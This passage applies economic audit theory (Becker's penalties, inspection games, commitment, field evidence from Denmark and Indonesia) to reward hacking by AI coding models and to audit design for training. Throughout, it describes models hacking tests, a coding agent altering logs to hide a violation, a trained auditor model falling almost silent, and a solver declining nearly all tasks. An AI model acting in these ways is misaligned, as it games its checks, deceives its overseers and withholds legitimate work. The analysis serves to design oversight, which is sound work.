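Let *u* be the reward for a claim of success that the developer doesn't review, and let a false claim earn 0 when a review exposes it. A false claim then earns (1 − *p*)*u* on average, which is no better than an honest label if (1 − *p*)*u* ≤ 0.2. Brzustowski and Erlanson derive the same condition for permits. The developer can lower *p* by lowering *u* and make up the difference with a bonus for claims that pass expert review. Each of the following schemes gives an honest success an average reward of 1.

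| Scheme | Reward without review | Reward after passing review | Claims reviewed | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | none unreviewed | 1 | 100% | $55,000 |
| Random review, no bonus | 1 | 1 | 80% | $44,000 |
| Random review, small bonus | 0.5 | 1.33 | 60% | $33,000 |
| Random review, large bonus | 0.25 | 4 | 20% | $11,000 |

Randomness alone cuts the number of reviews by only a fifth, because a model caught making a false claim loses only the reward for that claim. Adding the bonus cuts reviews much further, since reward points are free. These figures assume that the model responds to average rewards and can recognise when its output is a hack. In the last scheme, four out of five honest successes earn 0.25, barely more than a labelled hack. The three random schemes also give the model the same average reward for lying as for honesty, so the developer should review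 slightly more often than the table shows.

Some developers may not want to reward an honestly reported success less than it deserves just because nobody reviewed it. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) impose this restriction in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, which models students who grade their own home exams. Each student reports a score between 0 and 1, and the examiner can call some students in for a supervised test. No honest student may receive less than their true score, and no grade may be lower than −*ξ*.

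Meir and colleagues' rule gives every report up to a cutoff *γ* a grade of *γ* without a check. For a higher report *t*, the examiner checks with probability (*t* − *γ*)/(*t* + *ξ*). The student gets the reported grade unless a check shows it to be false, in which case the grade is −*ξ*. A false report above the cutoff therefore yields *γ* on average. They prove that for any other rule meeting their conditions, some choice of *γ* requires no more checks and gives weak students no more in excess grades.

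For the coding model, the report could be the share of untested inputs on which the code will work. With a cutoff of 0.2 and no negative rewards, the developer would review 60% of outputs with a report of 0.5 and 80% of those with a report of 1, which is the table's figure for random review without a bonus. If the reward could fall to −1, these rates would drop to 20% and 40%.

These rates assume that the model knows the share and that a review measures it exactly. Under the basic rule, a model that honestly claimed 0.9 would lose its whole reward if a review measured 0.87. For noisy checks, Meir and colleagues use proper scoring rules, which reward honest estimates and include the squared-error reward for stated confidence.

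How the audit rate changes with the claim also matters. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) predicts that firms' declared profits will bunch at an audit cutoff, on the side that avoids an audit, and cites studies that found similar bunching around real tax thresholds. Under Meir and colleagues' rule, the audit rate rises smoothly from zero at the cutoff, so no false claim is more profitable than any other. If a developer reviewed every claim of 90% or more and none below 90%, a model that learned the rule would have an incentive to claim 89%.

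## The argument for rare checks and large penalties

In the random-review schemes for the coding model, the penalty for a false claim could not exceed the reward for that claim, so the developer had to review most claims or offer large bonuses. A developer who can impose heavier penalties can review fewer claims without offering large bonuses. Becker (1974) gave this argument its standard form in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 on how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them.

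Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. Society's loss is then the sum of three amounts:

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*.

Here *O* is the number of offences, and *D* is the harm they do minus what offenders gain. *C* is the cost of police and courts, which rises with the probability of conviction, *p*. The last term is the cost of punishment. Each punishment costs the offender *f*, and *b* converts that into a cost to society. For fines, *b* is about zero, because other people receive what the offender pays. For prison, *b* is greater than one, because society pays for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

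If offenders care only about average outcomes, the number of offences depends only on the product *pf*. A government that halves *p* and doubles *f* therefore leaves the number of offences and the total burden of punishment unchanged, but spends less on police and courts. It can then repeat the change. Becker concludes that in this case the loss is lowest with *p* "arbitrarily close to zero" and *f* high enough to keep the product where the government wants it.

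In the language of audits, an expected penalty deters a violation that gains *g* when *pF* ≥ *g*, so the smallest penalty that works is *F* = *g*/*p*. For a reward hack that gains 1, the developer can choose among these combinations in a batch of 10,000 outputs:

| Audit probability | Penalty needed | Expert reviews | Review cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 20% | 5 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
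| 2% | 50 | 200 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | $100 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | one every ten batches | $1 |

At 0.1%, expert review costs no more than running the tests.

The argument depends on several premises. The principal can make penalties as large as it wishes and impose them at no cost. The agent is risk-neutral and knows both *p* and *F*. Audits are always accurate, and penalties need not vary with the severity of the violation. Economists have challenged each of these premises, and Becker raised some of the difficulties in the original essay.

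### Agents who cannot pay

Most agents can lose only a limited amount, which economists call limited liability. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cause accidents and own less than the damages they would owe. Since they can't lose more than they own, they take too little care. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%, and an accident does 100 of harm. Someone with 100 to lose takes the precaution because it saves them 5 on average, but someone with 40 to lose would save only 2, so they skip it.

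If the penalty is limited to *W*, the audit probability must be at least *g*/*W* to deter hacks. If the developer can take at most 5 from a hack that gains 1, it has to review 20% of outputs, which costs $20,000 per batch. With 500 hacks in the batch, that is $40 for each hack deterred. A developer who thinks a typical hack does less than $40 of damage would be better off tolerating the hacks. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, starts from this kind of compromise and describes the goal of enforcement as the degree of compliance that a society "believes it can afford".

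A principal can often give the agent more to lose. Prison can punish people who have no money, though at a cost to everyone else. A contractor can post a deposit or risk losing future work, and a bonus for passing an audit also helps. These measures raise the limit on penalties but don't remove it, so Shavell's objection still holds for people and firms, and audits can't become arbitrarily rare.

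The coding model has no wealth that could run out, and the developer can enter a reward of −1,000 as easily as a reward of 1. Formally, the first premise holds much better for a model than for criminals, although many training algorithms rescale or cap extreme rewards, which again limits the penalty.

### Attitudes to risk

Becker's case becomes stronger if agents dislike risk, because a rare, heavy penalty deters them more than its average cost would suggest. Take someone with wealth of 100 whose satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth, and who could gain 1 from a violation. At an audit probability of 2%, the penalty needed to deter this person is 44, compared with 50 for a risk-neutral agent. At 1%, the penalties are 75 and 100.

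The same fear does harm when the penalties fall on people whom the law doesn't want to deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that this can make the best fine much smaller than the largest possible one. A firm may break a contract because keeping it would cost far more than it is worth to the customer, and everyone is better off if the firm breaks it and pays. For the person with wealth of 100, a 20% chance of losing 5 is about as bad as losing 1.01 for certain. A 2% chance of losing 50 is as bad as losing 1.17, and a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as losing 1.99. The average loss is 1 in all three cases. The fine only transfers money, but bearing the risk makes the person worse off without benefiting anyone else.

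If the penalty deters everyone, nobody bears the risk of being penalized. Polinsky and Shavell's objection therefore applies only if some violations are worth tolerating or audits wrongly condemn honest people. A developer has no reason to tolerate hacks, and standard reinforcement learning aims to maximize average reward, which makes the model risk-neutral in theory. The objection therefore largely doesn't apply to models, but it still applies to people who label data or write code under audit.

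Agents who enjoy risk are also a problem for Becker's conclusion. Halving the audit probability then requires more than doubling the penalty to deter them equally, and the best policy sets both at moderate levels. Becker suspected that real offenders enjoy risk, because people with court experience generally believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity.

### What the agent believes about audits

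A penalty can deter only agents who expect it. In *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*, Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) accept Becker's conclusion for people who know their chances of being caught, but find that lower penalties and more spending on enforcement may be better when people perceive those chances imperfectly.

Suppose agents misjudge the audit probability by up to one percentage point in either direction. With a true rate of 2% and a penalty of 50, they will estimate the expected penalty at between 0.5 and 1.5. With a rate of 20% and a penalty of 5, they will estimate it at between 0.95 and 1.05. The true value is 1 in both cases, but many more agents will misbehave, or be needlessly frightened, under the first policy. This difference depends on the errors being the same size at both audit rates. If agents instead believed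 every rate was half its true value, they would underestimate the expected penalty by half under either policy.

The chance of detection can also vary between agents. Bebchuk and Kaplow's companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, finds that the case for maximal penalties is certain to hold only if the authority knows, before it spends anything on an investigation, how hard the person will be to catch. Otherwise, smaller penalties may be better. Hacks also vary in how hard they are to detect. An expert will spot a stored table of answers at once, but might notice a subtler fault only one time in ten. At an audit probability of 2%, the penalty would have to be 50 for the first hack and 500 for the second.

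The developer can answer both points by raising the penalty. A penalty of 100 deters agents who believe that the audit rate is 1%, and a penalty of 500 deters both obvious and subtle hacks. In law, penalties with such a margin of safety also scare people away from conduct that does more good than harm. Hacks do no good, so a developer can avoid this problem if its audits never condemn honest work.

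But no margin is wide enough to deter an agent who believes that audits never happen, and very rare audits encourage that belief. A contractor who submits 500 pieces of work at an audit rate of 0.1% has a 61% chance of never being audited. The objection holds for such an agent, and it gets stronger as *p* falls. Announcing the rate might help, if the contractor believes the announcement. For a model in training, it isn't clear that "belief" is the right word for whatever connects past audits to present behaviour.

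### Punishing the innocent

Suppose an audit catches a share *d* of the violations it looks at and wrongly condemns a share *e* of the honest work. A violator expects to lose *pdF*, and an honest agent expects to lose *peF*. Only the difference deters, so the condition becomes

*p*(*d* − *e*)*F* ≥ *g*.

Stigler made the same point without the algebra. Convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the gap between the punishment that criminals and honest people can expect. Defending innocent people also uses resources, and mistakes reduce public confidence in the system.

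The smallest penalty that works is now *g*/(*p*(*d* − *e*)). At that penalty, an honest agent's average loss is *ge*/(*d* − *e*), which doesn't depend on the audit probability. If audits catch 90% of hacks and wrongly flag 5% of honest outputs, the average loss on an honest output is about 0.06 whether the developer reviews everything or almost nothing. Rarer audits make the loss less likely but larger. An honest output has a 0.1% chance of losing 59 at an audit rate of 2%, and a 0.005% chance of losing 1,176 at an audit rate of 0.1%.

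A risk-neutral agent who can't leave would be indifferent between these, so errors alone don't defeat Becker's argument. But they seriously weaken it when agents are risk-averse. An honest contractor who faces even a remote chance of ruin may ask for higher pay or refuse the work, and the most careful people may be the first to refuse.

Large penalties do leave the developer with money to check its findings. In a batch with 500 hacks, the 200 reviews at a 2% audit rate would produce about 19 findings, roughly half of them wrong. Reviewing all of these a second time would cost about $190 in total. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently and the developer imposes a penalty only when both agree, the share of audited honest outputs it penalizes falls from 5% to 0.25%. The share of audited hacks it penalizes also falls, from 90% to 81%, but a slightly higher penalty makes up for that.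 An honest output then loses only 0.003 on average.

However, the assumption that reviewers make independent errors is hard to satisfy. Two reviewers who misread an ambiguous specification in the same way will agree with each other, and adding a third won't help if that reviewer misreads it too. Some wrongful penalties will remain, and their effect on a trained model is harder to determine than their effect on an agent who calculates expected payoffs.

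### Penalties that nobody wants to impose

Becker noted that judges and juries might refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and credited the economist Evsey Domar with stressing the point. The cost of obtaining a conviction would then rise with *f* as well as with *p*. Cutting *p* and raising *f* could make enforcement more expensive, and the best policy might keep both at moderate levels even if offenders dislike risk. English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries threatened death for many lesser crimes, but Becker remarks that the authorities seldom carried out the sentence.

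Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, based a theory on this reluctance. A juror who must be sure beyond reasonable doubt has more reason to hesitate when a wrongful conviction would do more harm. The probability of conviction therefore falls as the penalty rises, so a harsher law can encourage crime. Andreoni concludes that the penalty should fit the crime.

Raising the penalty increases the expected penalty only if convictions fall by a smaller proportion than the penalty rises. Suppose reviewers confirm every hack they see when the penalty is 50, but only three in ten when it is 1,000, because they don't want to impose such a large loss based on a judgment call. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the expected penalty is then 0.3 instead of the 1 it would be if they confirmed every hack, and hacking is worthwhile. Raising the penalty further may not help if it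 makes reviewers even more lenient.

A developer can avoid this problem by separating the finding from the penalty. The expert reports whether the code does its job, and a program subtracts the points, so the expert doesn't have to know how many. This is easy with reward points, which nobody minds taking from a model. It is much harder when an audit of human work ends in dismissal and the manager who reads the report must also tell the worker. Andreoni's objection still applies wherever the person who decides on guilt knows and cares about the consequences.

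### Penalties that fit the offence

Stigler agreed that heavier punishment seemed a cheap way to increase deterrence, but looked for a reason to limit it. Becker's formula limits punishment by counting the offender's gain as a gain to society. Stigler found this implausible for crimes such as murder or arson, and instead considered how offenders choose between crimes. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well take $5,000. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, the law gives an attacker no reason to stop short of murder.

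Marginal deterrence is the extra discouragement that a worse offence carries. It requires the expected penalty to rise at least as fast as the gain. Suppose a minor hack writes a special case for one test and gains 1, while a severe hack rewrites the test program, earns passes on two other tasks as well, and gains 3. With a 2% audit rate and a penalty of 50 for either hack, the expected penalty is 1, which deters the minor hack by cancelling its gain but leaves the severe hack with a net gain of 2 on average.

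Penalties of 50 for the minor hack and 150 for the severe one would solve the problem at no extra cost. If the developer can't impose a penalty above 50, it has to raise the audit rate to 6%, which increases the cost of review from $2,000 to $6,000. It should also cut the penalty for the minor hack to about 17. If both penalties were 50, the minor hack would lose 2 on average and the severe one would break even, so an agent that was determined to cheat would choose the severe one.

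Stigler's objection thus applies mainly when penalties have reached a ceiling, because a principal with no ceiling can always set a higher penalty for a worse offense. A related problem arises within a single long task. Once a coding agent has done something that carries the maximum penalty, such as looking up the original fix, the threat of punishment gives it no reason not to alter the log to hide what it did.

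The principal can also vary the chance of detection with the size of the offence. Stigler expects the state to pursue larger crimes more tenaciously, and notes that people who offend often are more likely to get caught at least once. With a 2% audit rate, someone who cheats 50 times has a 64% chance of being caught at least once. This added risk for repeat offenders favours a few large offences over many small ones, which is another reason to reserve the heaviest penalties for the worst conduct.

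### Unlimited penalties in theory written for AI

Several of these replies amount to raising the penalty further, so they depend on it having no cap. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, make that assumption for AI agents. In their theory, a designer doesn't know what an agent wants or can do. The agent first makes a report, such as a description of itself or its score on a test. The designer then recommends a course of action and attaches a reward to every action the agent might take. The reward can be any number, or minus infinity, which marks the action as prohibited.

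No gain can offset a penalty of minus infinity, so the agent never chooses a prohibited action. Any positive probability of such a penalty would be enough, because the expected penalty would still be infinite. Minus infinity works in proofs, but a training algorithm that averages rewards would need a finite substitute.

Bergemann and colleagues use the device to find out which plans of action can be supported with rewards. They prohibit every action that the plan never recommends, so they only have to consider the agent's choice among recommended actions. The prohibitions also discourage false reports, because an agent that poses as another type must keep to the actions recommended for that type. In an example with several agents, they assume that rewards are free and unbounded. If the agents' beliefs about one another are sufficiently distinct, the designer can bring about any outcome by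 scoring what each agent reports about the others.

Even unlimited rewards can't support every plan when the designer sees only the action. Suppose the developer wants the coding model to repair easy bugs and admit defeat on hard ones, but only the model can tell which is which. The developer can prohibit tampering with the tests, but it can't prohibit repairs or admissions, since each is right for some bugs. Suppose also that, before any reward, the model prefers attempting a repair to admitting defeat by 2 points on easy bugs and by 5 points on hard ones. No bonus for admissions will work, because it would have to be at most 2 to keep the model from giving up on easy bugs and at least 5 to keep it from attempting hard ones.

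The paper's general test applies the same comparison to every cycle of situations. For each situation in a cycle, it measures how much the agent prefers the action recommended there to the action recommended in the next situation, then adds these amounts. Rewards can support the plan only if no cycle has a negative total. In the example, the total is 2 − 5 = −3, so rewards cannot support the plan.

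An audit that revealed whether a bug was hard would remove the obstacle. The developer could then penalise only repairs attempted on hard bugs, and if the penalty were unlimited, it could audit as rarely as it liked. But, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, a reward can depend only on what the evaluator can identify. An evaluator that has only the test results can't penalise hacks without penalising working fixes equally.

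## Commitment: whether the principal will carry out the audits

Suppose a developer tells its human contractors that it will audit slightly more than 2% of their code and deduct 50 for every hack it finds. Contractors who believe this have no reason to hack, so the developer pays about $2,000 per batch for reviews that find nothing. The developer is then tempted to skip the reviews, like the lender who would rather accept a low repayment than pay for an inspection. Contractors who expect the developer to skip the reviews will hack.

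Townsend's contracts and Border and Sobel's audit schemes assume commitment, meaning that the principal can fix an audit policy in advance and carry it out even when auditing is no longer in the principal's interest. Crescenzi (2013), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification*, concludes that without this ability the promise to audit isn't credible. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, described announced audits of this kind as "empty threats" and built a model of tax enforcement that rules them out.

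### The inspection game

Without commitment, auditing is a move in a game, and the principal audits only when it gains by doing so. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this inspection game to two AI models. A solver answers a prompt, and an auditor decides whether to have the answer checked. In the basic version, checks are always accurate.

Let *g* be the solver's gain from misbehaving. The solver receives *R* for a good answer and for any answer that escapes an audit, and a lower amount *P* if an audit finds the answer bad. At an audit probability of *p*, misbehaving gains *g* and costs *p*(*R* − *P*) on average. The solver is indifferent when

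*p* = *g*/(*R* − *P*).

The auditor gains *B* by catching a bad answer, pays *k* for every audit, and loses a further *w* if the answer turns out to be good. If a share *q* of answers is good, an audit is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qw* − *k* on average. This is zero when

*q* = (*B* − *k*)/(*B* + *w*).

These two rates form the equilibrium, provided that *g* is positive but smaller than the gap *R* − *P*, and that a catch is worth more than an audit costs. If the solver always behaved, the auditor would stop auditing, and the solver would then start to misbehave. That would make audits worthwhile again, and constant audits would bring back good behaviour. In equilibrium, each side therefore has to randomise at the rate that leaves the other indifferent, so the audit rate depends on the solver's payoffs and the compliance rate depends on the auditor's.

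For the coding example, suppose that catching a hack saves the developer $200, a review costs $10, and reviewing honest work does no further harm. Reviews pay for themselves only if more than one output in twenty is a hack, so compliance settles at 190/200, or 95%. With a gain of 1 from hacking, a batch of 10,000 outputs looks like this:

| Gap between reward and punishment | Audit rate | Review cost | Hacks submitted | Hacks caught, on average |
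|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 50 | 2% | $2,000 | 500 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $100 | 500 | 0.5 |

Without commitment, a heavier penalty reduces audits but not violations. If the auditor kept auditing at the old rate, the solver would stop misbehaving, so the auditor cuts back until misbehaving is worthwhile again. The developer gains nothing overall, because its savings on review equal the value of the hacks it no longer catches. With commitment, an audit rate just above 2% and a gap of 50 would have prevented all 500 hacks for about the same $2,000.

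Changing the auditor's payoffs does reduce hacking in this game. If a review cost $5 instead of $10, the share of hacks would fall to 2.5%. If a review still cost $10 but a catch were worth $1,000, the share would fall to 1%. The audit rate would stay the same in both cases.

This result is the "paradox of penalties", which the political scientist George Tsebelis described in 1989 and 1990, and Agarwal and colleagues don't present it as new. In laboratory experiments they cite, heavier punishment does lead to less inspection, as the paradox predicts, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

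Whether a larger penalty leads to more or less checking can depend on whether the principal can commit to audits. In *Audit the Auditors* (2026), a stakeholder decides how closely to verify an auditor's work. When the auditor has more to lose from a failed audit, a stakeholder who can commit verifies more, because the auditor responds more strongly to the threat, while one who can't commit verifies less. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats the deterrence achieved by committing to a publicly known audit rate as an upper limit on what audits achieve without commitment.

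### When the auditor collects the fine

The paradox arises only if the auditor gains nothing from a larger penalty. In Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde's model, the tax authority maximises its revenue, including fines, after audit costs. Some taxpayers are honest by habit, while others cheat if they expect to gain from it.

In the earlier example, the rich owe 40, the poor owe 10, and an audit costs 6. Suppose half the taxpayers are rich and all are willing to cheat. If the authority confiscates a caught liar's entire wealth of 100, the fine is 60 on top of the tax. Graetz and colleagues' formulas then give an audit rate of one third for low reports, the same as the threshold with commitment, but one rich taxpayer in fourteen lies. With a fine of 30, the authority would audit half of the low reports and one rich taxpayer in nine would lie. The heavier fine reduces both audits and evasion, although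 only an infinite fine would end evasion.

A developer gains nothing from the reward points it deducts, so it cannot avoid the paradox this way unless it also values catching hacks more when they carry heavier penalties.

In their model, if too few taxpayers are willing to cheat for audits to be worthwhile, no one is audited and all of those taxpayers cheat. In the coding example, if hacks were possible on only 4% of tasks, a developer who finds reviews worthwhile only when the hack rate is above 5% would never review anything and would accept 400 hacks per batch. Once the number of taxpayers willing to cheat is large enough to make audits worthwhile, adding more doesn't increase total evasion, because each cheats less often.

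### Ways to make audits credible

A principal who can't commit to auditing can still write a contract that gives it a reason to audit later. In *Auditing Without Commitment*, Khalil (1997) studied such a principal hiring a producer whose costs it doesn't know. A producer who reports high costs must produce more than it would if the principal knew the costs, and the principal audits more often than one who could commit. In Crescenzi's lending model, the loan is larger without commitment. Its size works as a commitment device because checking the report is more worthwhile when more money depends on it.

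Another remedy is to delegate the audit decisions to someone with different incentives. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Melumad and Mookherjee (1989) consider a government that can commit only to overall totals in its audit policy, because outsiders can't see how it divides the audit budget. If it delegates audits to a manager whose pay depends on those totals, it can achieve the same welfare as a government with full commitment. It does worse if it commits to the totals but keeps control of the audits.

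In the inspection game, an auditor whose fee for each review covers its cost has no reason to stop when the work is honest, but an auditor paid only for catches does. Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet (2013), in *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing*, model auditors who each try to maximise the success rate of their own audits. They fitted the model to Italian data and calculated a loss compared with a policy fixed in advance.

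Delegation fails if the agent can win over the auditor. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, found that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very harsh penalties for fraud don't make auditing worthwhile. They use this result to explain the demand for independent external auditors.

A principal can also limit what it learns about the agent's report. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so it is less able to tell when an audit would be pointless.

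Planting violations is a more practical version of the same idea. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economist David Rahman's 2012 result that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation for the monitor to find. A developer could add known hacks to the queue for expert review. Reviewers would then have something to find even when the model had stopped hacking, and the developer would learn how many of the planted hacks they miss.

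### Audit rates in code and budgets that people can cut

An audit rate written into a training program is a commitment. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* fixed audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% for different runs, with penalties of 50, 20 and 5. Such a program draws outputs at random and applies the penalties whether or not recent reviews were worth the money. The model in training also doesn't need to believe an announced audit rate. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an "incentive" only in the sense that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable. As long as the program runs as written, a heavier penalty cannot lower the audit rate, so the paradox of penalties doesn't arise.

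However, the reviews need continued funding, and at $2,000 per batch, 1,000 batches cost $2 million. When reviews have worked, they find few hacks, so a manager who judges them by the number found will want to cut them. The model won't predict the cut, but hacks can then spread through training until somebody notices and restores the budget. Agarwal and colleagues note that learning in games of this kind can cycle without settling at the equilibrium. The manager should therefore compare the cost of reviews with the hacks that would occur without them, which can't be determined from the review findings alone.

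Human contractors can start breaking the rules because they suspect that auditing has been cut. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models firms that don't know whether their inspector is working normally or lacks capacity. Each missed audit makes a lack of capacity seem more likely. Under certain conditions, a run of missed audits leads every strategic firm to violate the rules, even though an inspector who is working normally makes the greatest possible effort.

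Suppose a contractor thinks it equally likely that the developer audits 20% of work or, after a budget cut, only 1%, so the expected audit rate is 10.5%. After ten pieces of work without an audit, the contractor will put the chance of the higher rate at about 11%, and the expected rate at 3%. If deterring hacking requires an expected rate of 5%, the contractor now has a reason to hack, even if the developer never cut the budget. A developer that is still auditing at the full rate would therefore benefit from publishing the number of audits it has carried out.

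Owners also decide how much verification to buy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and raising a proxy score, for instance by passing tests without doing the job. An owner can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that weakens the agent's incentive to raise the score. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, they increase the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income.

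Pinter finds that owners don't necessarily buy too little verification, even though each ignores the benefit to other firms of a lower common risk. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than it expected. A small cut in everyone's verification would raise welfare if there were no common risk, but with that risk it could raise or lower welfare.

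Shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output stays roughly the same while diversion and the common risk fall. These results are theoretical, and the wage effect relies on a fixed supply of labour. Owners in the model choose verification and capacity together, so they are never tempted to cancel verification once it has worked.

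### An auditor that is itself trained

A developer might replace expensive reviewers with a second model and train it alongside the first. The auditor's behaviour then depends on its own rewards, so the commitment problem recurs during training. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. The solver wrote a Python program or declined the task. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test to expose a bug or wrote none. Reference tests established whether each program was correct, so the experiment covers the auditor's incentives but not the scarcity of expert review.

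The researchers first gave each outcome a value. A correct program that the auditor left alone was worth 1, a caught bug 0.5, a declined task 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1. These values express what the developer wants and can differ from the rewards used in training.

The adaptive design chose among eight tables of training rewards. One, for example, rewarded the solver more for declining, and another rewarded the auditor more for catching bugs. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked a table, trained the solver and then the auditor with it, and measured the average value of the outcomes on separate tasks. It picked tables by Thompson sampling, which draws a random estimate of each table's value, with more spread for tables it has tried less, and selects the table with the highest estimate.

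The three main baselines were a fixed default reward table, fixed rewards of 0 and 1, and training the solver without an auditor. With the adaptive design, the hallucination rate (the share of all outputs that were wrong programs) fell from 61.9% to 28.6% on the validation tasks. This was 52% lower than the final rate of 59.8% for the best baseline, the default table. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive design's rate was 56.75%, which was 32% lower than the 84% for fixed rewards of 0 and 1.

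Under the fixed default table, the auditor almost stopped auditing. Partway through the run, it was silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with the inspection game, arguing that the auditor had less reason to audit as correct programs became common. But nearly 60% of outputs on the validation tasks were still wrong at the end, so bugs had not become rare there.

The default rewards suggest another cause. The auditor lost 2 for an invalid test and 0.15 for a valid test that missed a bug, but nothing for staying silent about a wrong program, so silence was safer for an auditor that often wrote poor tests. The auditor's silence also removed the solver's reason to decline hard tasks. The solver received 0.1 for either declining or writing a wrong program that the auditor missed, so once the auditor fell silent, a guess never earned less than declining and sometimes earned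 1.

Rewarding the solver for declining can cause a different collapse. A solver trained without an auditor and given 0.1 for each declined task declined 97.5% of the validation tasks and all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks. Its hallucination rate on the validation tasks was 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of them.

The adaptive design avoided this collapse, though its solver still declined far more often than the baselines. On LiveCodeBench it solved fewer tasks than the solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 and 1, and the average value of its outcomes was below that of the original model. When prevented from declining, it failed 86% of the validation tasks it would have declined, so it was mostly declining the right ones. It failed 58% of all validation tasks, close to the original hallucination rate of 61.9%, which suggests that most of the improvement came from declining rather than from better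 code.

The comparison also does not show how much the adaptive choice of rewards contributed. The program used each of the eight tables 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their values were close together. Simply rotating the tables might have worked as well, but none of the baselines did that. Each method also had only one training run.

Agarwal and colleagues propose, but did not test, a way to restore commitment. An expert or another outside judge reviews every answer that the trained auditor flags as suspicious. The judge also reviews each remaining answer with a fixed probability, using a random draw made after the solver and auditor have acted and hidden from both. An error found through this random review can lead to a penalty for both models.

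If the auditor flagged 300 of 10,000 outputs and the developer reviewed those plus a random 2% of the rest, the developer would pay for about 494 reviews, or $4,940. If the auditor stopped flagging, the developer would still review 200 outputs at random and catch some of the errors the auditor had let through. The penalty would still have to be large enough to deter errors at a 2% review rate.

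## Evidence from audited people, including annotators

Researchers working with governments have tested whether people respond to audits as the theory predicts. They assigned audits or warnings at random and compared the people who got them with those who didn't.

*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a trial on more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit. This design separates the effect of having been audited from the effect of expecting an audit.

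Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of their self-reported income. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties report to the tax office, such as wages reported by employers. Evasion on third-party-reported income was already close to zero, while evasion on self-reported income was substantial. Most Danish income is reported by third parties, so total evasion was modest. A tax office that looked only at the total might attribute people's honesty to its audits when it was really due to employers' records.

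Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a much larger change in the audit probability in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money. Each normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the money was awarded but before building began, 283 randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

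Olken measured theft by comparing what the village said it had spent on each road with an estimate of what the road had cost. For the estimate, engineers dug ten holes in each road to work out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken had first built four short test roads to find out how much material goes missing without any theft.

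In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. The size of this drop is somewhat uncertain. It shrinks from 8.5 to 4.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but when Olken included the culverts and walls built alongside the roads, it was about nine points in every version. The threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop, since villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those still waiting for a visit.

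A twenty-five-fold increase in the audit probability thus removed less than a third of the loss. The audits were fairly informative, and villages whose records the auditors judged to be better kept had less money missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Such breaches are rarely enough to convict anyone, and village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. Even when an audit is certain, the expected penalty is small if the chance of proof is small and the penalty is mild. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to lose from a bad report, and in their audited villages only about 6% of spending was missing.

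The audits also led project officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis that shares Olken's title, found that inviting villagers to monitor the project reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect where an audit was coming. Villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors. An organisation that introduces audits should therefore check whether its staff still report bad work.

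### Checking the people who check

Auditors also respond to incentives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor themselves. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this arrangement produced reports clustered just below the legal limit. Independent engineers measured the same plants and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably never took any.

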